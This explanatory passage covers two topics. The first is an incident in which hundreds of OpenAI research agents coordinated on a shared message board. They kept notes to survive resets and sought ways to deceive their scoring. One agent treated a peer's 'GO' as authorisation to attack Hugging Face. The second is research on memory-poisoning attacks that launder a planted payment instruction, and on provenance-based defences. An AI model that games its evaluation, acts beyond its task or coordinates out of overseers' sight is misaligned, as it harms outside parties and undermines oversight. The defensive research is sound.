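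Other mistakes did not last. The enclosed computers the agents worked in sometimes reset without warning, and agents on the board first blamed a shortage of memory. They dropped that explanation after some agents reported resets that had happened with memory still free. The belief about scoring was harder to correct because scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer, when it could normally no longer report anything.

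A reset returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left the board intact, so some agents seem to have kept backups of their notes there for their own later use. After one agent tried a risky way of causing a reset and never reported back, others posted warnings that the crash was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test.

The habit of looking for other agents' notes may also have passed between generations of agents through their weights, surviving after the notes were gone. On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the package store, which erased the messages on the old board. Two days later the agents had new boards. According to Simon Willison, a programmer who summarised a talk by OpenAI, training of the research model had begun on 11 June, and the model could use messages that earlier models had left. OpenAI also notes that the agents behind the July board had gone through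 training while an earlier board existed.

The founder's behaviour may have a simpler explanation, since a model with no memory of the old boards might have done the same. According to METR's record, the agent explored the store for seven hours before it posted its first request for help. Its written reasoning shows that it came to the idea of a message gradually, after it had noticed other agents at work. It also did not know that a different board had started about five hours earlier. Running the July tasks on a version of the model from before the first board would help to settle this.

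### Coordination, or copies of one model reading the same text

In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects talk of an agent civilisation and calls each agent a prompt loop, after the cycle of model calls that its harness runs. He first explained the "swarm" as a few loops that had started others to do parts of their work. On 1 September, after reading METR's report more closely, he corrected this to many hundreds of independent loops. He also noted, citing other commentators, that the model had reportedly been tuned towards cooperation, so messages between loops were perhaps to be expected.

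OpenAI's statements support that point. OpenAI says on its website that in a fraction of its training and test samples, models can delegate work to other agents, which can then communicate. A reader of Newport's post quotes OpenAI's technical report as saying the company trained the research model for "persistence and multiagent collaboration".

If Newport is right, the agents needed no common purpose. Hundreds of copies of one model had similar tasks, read the same text and responded in similar ways. Some of METR's figures fit this explanation well. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined it. METR had a model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 of them as interested in the scoring, but only 25 as motivated by an assignment or a division of labour and 21 by a wish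 to help other agents. Most seem to have joined because the same news looked useful to each of them, although METR had little time to check the labels.

The division of work is harder to explain this way, because copies that respond alike to the same text should all start on the same job. The agents addressed almost 25,000 messages to particular recipients. They assigned tasks, and some waited for others. When one agent's shared file disappeared, a teammate did not replace it immediately because the file had an owner. The teammate announced a countdown, heard no objection and uploaded its copy, and the owner later accepted the change. Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information that only others could use. METR judges that the group reached several results that were beyond even a long-lived single agent of similar ability. But the agents never found the general method they wanted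 for deceiving the scoring, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination was wasted.

Venkatesh Rao, in an AI-assisted essay for his newsletter *Contraptions*, separates three claims that people in this debate tend to merge. He thinks the agents clearly planned and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown them inventing a final goal of their own. Newport mainly argues against the picture of a single entity with malicious intent, which METR does not defend. The remaining dispute is over how much the messages changed each agent's behaviour beyond what its training and task would have produced.

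Rao proposes altering the text, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. For the message board, this test could mean giving fresh copies of the model the same tasks under different conditions.

| Condition | Expected if training and task explain the behaviour | Expected if the messages explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No board | Agents start the same projects separately | The large projects do not form |
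| Findings on the board, but no assignments | Agents divide the work about as well as before | More agents duplicate one another's work |
| Assignments swapped between agents | Agents keep to much the same work | Agents follow the swapped assignments |

A further run, using a model without training in cooperation, would show how much that training contributed.

The history of one convention provides a small natural version of this test. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a place on the board for messages to itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, created one because the main list had grown too long. About eight hours after that, the idea was copied by an agent that had inspected someone else's mailbox, and whose own mailbox eventually collected 124 entries. Two copies of similar models therefore found the same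 solution to the same problem independently, and it then spread through reading, so each interpretation explains part of this history.

Nobody has published the full test. METR could not query the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. But GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, and researchers could try a harmless version of the test with it.

METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of its roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. That model had taken part in the incident, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR warns that this may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. Newport adds that a model's written reasoning does not always show what produced its answer. Records of which agent read a message, and what it did next, are better evidence than what the agent wrote about a "collective".

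### Who could write, who had written, and who was watching

Until early July, OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package store, so it couldn't be used to identify which agent had left a note. OpenAI then removed that credential from new work, but agents could still write to the store. Agents chose the names on their own messages. METR later searched the transcripts and traced almost every message it looked up to the agent that wrote it, but the agents reading the messages did not have the transcripts.

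On 13 July an agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically. By the end of that day at least 19 had published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages. A later group of agents found the board and started signing their messages too. The signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but nothing tied the first use of a key to a particular agent. One agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking it.

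Even a perfect signature would not have shown whether the sender had the authority to approve an action. Rao recounts an episode from OpenAI's report in which an agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and proceeded. In another case, an agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to a dataset, and dropped the plan when another agent objected. Both times, an agent accepted a decision from a peer that had no right to make it, much as Ash had accepted approval from someone who was not its owner. Pang and colleagues' software loops also coordinate through a shared store, but they accept approvals only from listed accounts.

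OpenAI's staff could have read the board, since its messages were in abbreviated English rather than caches. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board then in use. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to it again, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know about the board or its significance when they dealt with an outage of the store in early July. The company detected the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

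Reading one agent's transcript at a time may miss this kind of exchange. Another LessWrong commenter worries that harmful coordination won't be obvious in any single transcript, and that the models that summarise transcripts for staff may describe it too favourably. The two cases differ greatly in scale. In the laboratory, twenty researchers probed six agents and identified at least ten significant security breaches in two weeks. METR's investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days, and still had to accept much of the analysis without checking it.

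## Tracing where a memory came from and what it may authorise

On OpenAI's message board, an agent could read a claim without knowing who had made it or why. An agent can have the same problem with its own notes if it saves a summary of a web page and has only that summary in a later run. In memory poisoning, an attacker exploits this by placing false or harmful text where an agent is likely to read and save it.

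Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, examine how summarising affects text that contains an attacker's instruction. The summary often keeps the instruction but drops its source, so the instruction looks like the user's own history or an established procedure. They call this provenance laundering.

### How a line on a web page becomes a payment rule

Suppose Agent A visits a supplier's website to look up delivery terms. A fraudster has added a line to the page asking customers to pay all future invoices to a new bank account ending in 4471. At the end of its run, Agent A saves the note "Payment rule: pay this supplier at the account ending 4471," without recording that the instruction came from a website. Three weeks later, Agent B loads the note, receives an invoice with the same account number, and pays it because the two match.

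Xu and colleagues tested this in two stages. In the first task, a model read hostile text and wrote a memory. In the second, an agent retrieved the memory and could take an action such as a payment or a deletion. An attack succeeded if the agent took the attacker's action without the user requesting or confirming it. With memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, 28 of 30 invented attacks succeeded. The researchers also adapted 96 attacks from AgentDojo, a public set of banking, chat, travel and office tasks, and 49% of these succeeded.

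Attack success rates understate how often information about a memory's source is lost. When a smaller Qwen model wrote the memories, only 8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but 99% of the memories presented the outside text as more authoritative than it was. These memories stay in the store, where another model might act on them later.

Filters that read the text are poor at stopping these attacks. A filter that searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" stopped none of the 28 successful attacks, because the summaries no longer contained those phrases. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had models score memories for maliciousness from 0 to 100. The strictest setting that allowed every legitimate action still let 26% of the attacks succeed, and the only setting that stopped every attack also stopped every legitimate action. State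 appraisal had the same weakness in mobile agents, since a false record can be entirely plausible.

### The least trusted source

Xu and colleagues propose that a summary should never have more authority than the material behind it. In its simplest form, the rule for a memory *m* with sources *s* is

A(*m*) = min A(*s*), taken over all the sources.

Suppose a company gives a web page level 0, a tool level 1, another agent level 2 and the user level 3. Agent A's summary draws on the finance manager's instruction to pay invoices below €2,000, the purchasing database and the supplier's web page. Its authority is

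min(3, 1, 0) = 0.

If a payment requires level 3, this summary cannot authorise one. Agent B may still use it to answer a question about delivery terms.

Xu and colleagues apply the rule to each claim in a memory instead of to the whole memory. The €2,000 limit comes only from the manager, so it keeps level 3, and Agent B can use it when paying other suppliers. The account number comes from the web page and has level 0. A payment to that account depends on both claims, so it fails. Their own six-level scale ranks an explicit confirmation by the user above something that appears in the user's history.

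### Three ways to enforce the rule

Xu and colleagues' memory firewall is a program that sits between the agent, its memory store and its tools. It works at two moments.

When the model writes a memory, the firewall records the source, the trust level and any changes to the text. It identifies the source by the channel through which the text arrived, so a web page containing the text "the user has confirmed this" is still recorded as a web page. If a trusted search tool returns a page from the internet, the result gets the page's trust level, not the tool's.

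When the agent proposes an action, the firewall looks for the memories that led to it. It uses their identifiers if the agent cites them, and otherwise matches details such as account numbers and file names. If several memories match, it applies the lowest of their levels. Outside text is enough to justify a search, but sending, deleting, paying or changing a password requires a recorded confirmation from the user.

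*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) also protects the records against tampering. The writer of each memory signs its text, its trust label and a list of the earlier memories it came from, so anyone who edits the label in storage breaks the signature. The system adds a fingerprint of every entry to a Merkle log, which repeatedly combines fingerprints in pairs until one value represents the whole log. Changing any old entry changes that value. MemLineage checks the signature and the log when it retrieves a memory, and checks the trust labels again before a sensitive action.

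Each link from an earlier memory to a new one has a weight from 0 to 1 that estimates how much the earlier memory influenced the new one. The new memory takes the least trusted label among the earlier memories whose weight exceeds a threshold. In the simplest setting, every memory the agent had just retrieved gets a weight of 1. A second model can instead estimate the weights, which avoids marking a summary as untrusted because of a page that barely influenced it.

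Those estimates can also let an untrusted label disappear. Suppose the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further summary:

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

With a threshold of 0.3, the label survives four summaries and is lost at the fifth. MemLineage then finds no influential source and treats the memory as trusted. An attacker could cause the same failure by getting the second model to underestimate an influence. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter mode that refuses sensitive actions when a memory has no recorded source, but this mode also blocked a genuine instruction that a user had saved directly.

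Louck argues that a defence is unsafe if it relies on evidence an attacker can change, and describes three ways to change it. The agent may paraphrase the text and lose the link to its source, a trusted tool may repeat the text, or several planted items may appear to confirm one another. Louck's scheme, origin-bound authority, labels each item according to its channel when it enters memory. Anything the agent or a tool makes from the item inherits the label. Just before a payment, the program checks where the payee's details came from.

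| | Memory firewall | MemLineage | Origin-bound authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded at writing | Source, trust level, changes to the text | Writer, trust label, earlier memories and their weights | Channel of origin |
| Protection against tampering | The model cannot edit the records | Signatures and a Merkle log | A chained log of writes and decisions |
| Check before an action | Lowest trust level against the risk of the action | Labels on the memories behind each detail | Origin of the key detail, such as the payee |
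| If the source is unknown | Refuses risky actions | Trusts the memory, unless in strict mode | Lets the agent's own notes inform answers but not trigger actions |

Louck's scheme and MemLineage are more alike than Louck suggests, because both need a record of what each note was derived from. In Louck's scheme, a note can inherit a label only if the program has recorded what the agent read before writing it. When an agent paraphrases a retrieved memory, MemLineage's simplest setting would in many cases keep the link between the paraphrase and the original. Louck tested a rule in the style of MemLineage, applied after that link had been lost, rather than Ouyang and Hou's own program.

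### Attacks before and after

In Xu and colleagues' main tests, the firewall stopped every attack and allowed every legitimate action. In one set, built from recorded AgentDojo runs, all 629 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. None succeeded against the firewall, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.5%. In a smaller test on a local web server, the unprotected agent carried out all 20 attacks. A content filter let six of them through and blocked all five legitimate tasks, while the firewall got all 25 cases right. In a separate pilot, the firewall added about 0.15 milliseconds to each decision.

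This perfect record is partly a result of the test design. Every legitimate high-risk action came with a recorded confirmation and no attack did, so a gate that looks for confirmations had little chance of confusing the two. In the original AgentDojo cases, the unprotected agent completed 1 of 24 legitimate tasks and the protected agent completed all 24. Refusing actions cannot make an agent more capable, so the two agents must also have differed in how they wrote or scored memories.

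The tests with damaged records are more informative. When Xu and colleagues removed 20% of the source records, 19% of legitimate actions failed but no attack succeeded. When they mixed the right memory with 20 decoys and retrieved only ten items, 21% of legitimate actions failed, and again no attack succeeded. But when they forged 10% of the confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

They also tried telling the model where each memory came from without enforcing any limit. With Qwen2.5-3B, 29 of the 30 invented attacks then succeeded, compared with 26 when the memories did not preserve their sources. Giving the model a label to read therefore does not replace a program that can refuse an action.

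Ouyang and Hou simulated three kinds of attack, each with a fixed script, and all three succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped only the attack in which an unregistered writer had planted the memory. In the other two, the agent had written and signed the harmful memory itself, so the signature was genuine. MemLineage stopped all three. In a test with a live model, GPT-5.3-codex took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials without protection and in none of 20 with MemLineage. Zero in 20 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%.

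Louck compared five approaches on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The direct attacks left the hostile text unchanged in memory, while the laundered attacks used the three methods of hiding its origin.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
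| Derivation links | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Labels that last for one session | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Origin-bound authority | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Louck also ran the scheme on Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores. Attack success fell from 50% to 0% (0 of 96 runs), and 95 of 96 legitimate actions went through both with and without the defence. On four attacks published by other researchers, success fell from 38% to 0% (0 of 1,152 attempts).

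Louck built the competing defences, and in the five-way comparison the test program supplied the correct origin for every item. The zeros therefore show that the rule works when the labels are right, but they are weaker evidence of how often a real harness would label a memory correctly.

### What the machine-checked proofs cover

Louck used TLC, a program that explores every state a small model of a system can reach. The model had three memory slots, up to two sessions and an attacker who could launder text. TLC found a three-step attack on a gate that relied on content or derivation links: store untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it. It also found an attack when Louck turned off write-time labelling. It found no violation in the complete scheme's 3,270 reachable states.

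To go beyond three slots, Louck had TLC start from every state that satisfied a set of safety conditions, including states the system could never reach. No single step from any of these states broke the conditions. Louck then argued by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference, and left a computer-checked proof of this to future work.

In this model, paraphrasing a memory can change its text and its derivation links, but not its origin label. The proof shows that the gate is safe as long as the labels stay attached, but not that a program can attach the right label after a language model has merged fifty texts into one paragraph.

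### How caution spreads through summaries

Suppose 2% of an agent's sources are untrusted, and each summary draws on 50 sources. If the sources are independent, the chance that a summary has no untrusted source is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The other 64% of summaries get the lowest label.

A summary of summaries is even less likely to depend only on trusted sources. If an agent combines ten summaries of 50 sources each, with no overlap, the result depends on 500 sources. The chance that all of them are trusted is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, about 1 in 24,000.

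Untrusted sources often come in clusters, which reduces the problem. If Agent A reads all its web pages on Mondays, its summaries from other days can stay free of untrusted material. Labelling individual claims also helps, because a claim that rests on two of the fifty sources has about a 4% chance of including an untrusted one (1 − 0.98²).

Ouyang and Hou show the benefit of finer labels in 13 test actions, such as bank transfers and emails, where trusted and untrusted information appeared together. A gate that refused whenever any untrusted text was present blocked every action. A gate that checked each detail separately blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and still let nine of the actions go through. Ouyang and Hou wrote these cases to show the difference, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere.

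An invoice routine would run into this problem every day, because invoices come from outside the company. The amount and account number on an invoice start at level 0, even if the supplier is honest. The company therefore needs a regular way to raise the authority of both.

### Releasing a marked memory

A person can approve the action. In Louck's scheme, an approval covers one payment to one payee for one amount, and the agent can use it only once. It no longer applies if anyone changes the account number afterwards. Xu and colleagues also allow a confirmation with an expiry date or a spending limit, although their tests used only a simple yes or no. For example, a finance manager could confirm an account once for all payments below €2,000 until the end of the year. Xu and colleagues did not measure how carefully people check repeated requests, and a manager who sees dozens a day may start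 approving them without looking.

Louck's scheme can also release a detail when at least two independent trusted sources support it, much as accounts offices compare an invoice with both the purchase order and the delivery record. When Louck removed this option in a separate test, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%.

The sources have to be independent. Louck simulated attackers who controlled some of the trusted sources. No attack succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% succeeded with two independent ones. When the two sources shared an upstream system, attacks succeeded just as often if the program merely counted sources, but none did if it recognised the connection. A purchasing database and an accounting system might both copy their bank details from the same supplier file, so their agreement would prove little. Confirmation from the supplier's bank would be better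 evidence.

MemLineage can replace an untrusted detail with a trusted one. Ouyang and Hou tested this on six combinations of a banking task and an attack, using an agent they had made unusually willing to follow instructions in tool output. Without a defence, all six attacks succeeded. MemLineage stopped them all. The agent finished two of the six original tasks when MemLineage just refused the attacker's payments, and four when it replaced the untrusted details.

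The trusted values in this test came from the benchmark's answers, and a company would need an equally reliable source of bank details. If the supplier really had changed banks, the program might replace the new account with the old one. It would then be safer to hold the payment and ask the supplier, using contact details that did not come from the web page.

### What a correct label leaves open

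The four-level scale gives another agent level 2, but that agent may have been misled. If Agent B labels Agent A's note by its sender, the line from the web page rises from level 0 to level 2 in one handoff. To prevent this, Agent A has to send the note's original label as well, and Agent B has to use the lower of the two:

min(2, 0) = 0.

This works only if Agent B can trust the program that recorded Agent A's labels.

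Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, describe how the problem could reach a company's software. An attacker hides an instruction in a comment on a proposed code change. One agent reviews the change and stores a summary of the comment, and another later retrieves the summary as trusted information and releases malicious code. *AgentKernel* proposes a layer beneath all the agents that labels each memory item and gives every agent a verifiable identity. The paper presents a design and a security analysis. Xu and colleagues and Louck do not test transfers between agents. Ouyang and Hou count messages from agents on untrusted hosts as external. This is safe, but such an agent cannot authorise anything without one of the forms of release.

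People can be misled too. If the finance manager copies the fraudulent account number from an email and tells Agent A to use it, the number has level 3, and every label and signature is genuine.

Labels also depend on connecting an action to the memories behind it. This is fairly easy when an account number appears in both, but harder when an agent assembles a detail from several fragments. Louck's scheme can miss the connection if this happens entirely within the model's context, and carrying labels through such reasoning remains an open problem.

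The influence of untrusted memories on what agents say is even harder to control. Louck reports that these memories continued to bias agents' answers under every defence, including origin-bound authority, which restricts only actions with consequences. Suppose the web page describes the supplier as a long-standing approved partner. Agent B might repeat this in a recommendation to the finance manager, who then approves the payment. The approval is genuine, but the claim on the web page influenced it. Displaying the source beside the recommendation would give the manager a chance to notice where the claim came from.

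A gate also has nothing to check when a memory leads an agent not to act. If a planted note causes Agent B to leave out a warning about an unusual invoice, the agent makes no tool call. The company can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by putting the warning in ordinary code that runs for every invoice.

### Deleting a memory and recalling its copies

Suppose the company discovers that the account ending in 4471 belongs to a fraudster. Deleting Agent A's note does not delete the summaries that other runs have made from it. Ding and colleagues list five conditions that agents with lasting state should meet, one of which is that deletions spread to derived records. They observe that nothing in a language-model agent currently prevents a deleted record from surviving in a derived one.

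MemLineage's lists of earlier memories could help find the copies in one store. A program would start with the note, find every memory that lists it as a source, then every memory that lists one of those, and continue until it found no more. It should follow weak links as well as strong ones, because including an unaffected memory would only lead to an unnecessary review. It would still miss any memory whose source the agent had failed to record.

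The company also needs to know what its agents did with the note. Louck's scheme logs every action it allows or refuses, so an investigator could search the log for payments to the account. The log had no effect on attacks or completed tasks in Louck's tests, but it would be useful for this investigation, though it cannot recover the money.

Deleting a memory can hide evidence, so MemLineage keeps a record of the deletion. The host adds a log entry, called a tombstone, that names the memory and gives the reason for deleting it. The original fingerprint stays in the log, so an attacker cannot remove a record without leaving a trace. Since the fingerprint does not contain the memory's text, the company could erase personal data and still prove that an entry had existed.

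Copies held by other agents are a larger problem, and none of the three schemes has a tested way to recall them. Suppose Agent A passed the payment rule to five agents, and each passed it to five more, making 30 copies. Each agent that receives a recall notice has a 90% chance of applying it and forwarding it to the agents it supplied. On average this removes

5 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.9² = 24.75 copies,

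so about five remain. If all 30 agents instead checked a central list, and each check worked 90% of the time, three would remain. Any of these could pass the rule on again.

If the rule expired unless someone renewed it each month, it would eventually stop working even in agents that never receive the notice. But the receiving agent's harness would have to enforce the expiry date, and an agent that had rewritten the rule in its own words might have dropped both the date and the identifier, just as summaries drop constraints. A stored KV cache could also keep some of the rule's influence after the text was removed.

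A recall notice needs its own authority, because an attacker could use a false one to remove a genuine fraud check. Ding and colleagues list rollback among the ways attackers can exploit lasting state. A cautious design would let a recall lower a memory's authority to 0 without deleting it. Agent B could still read the rule, and a person could restore its authority if the notice proved false, but no payment could depend on it in the meantime.

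The company can also block the account number in the payment tool. This stops every agent that uses the tool from paying the account, including agents whose copies of the rule nobody has found.
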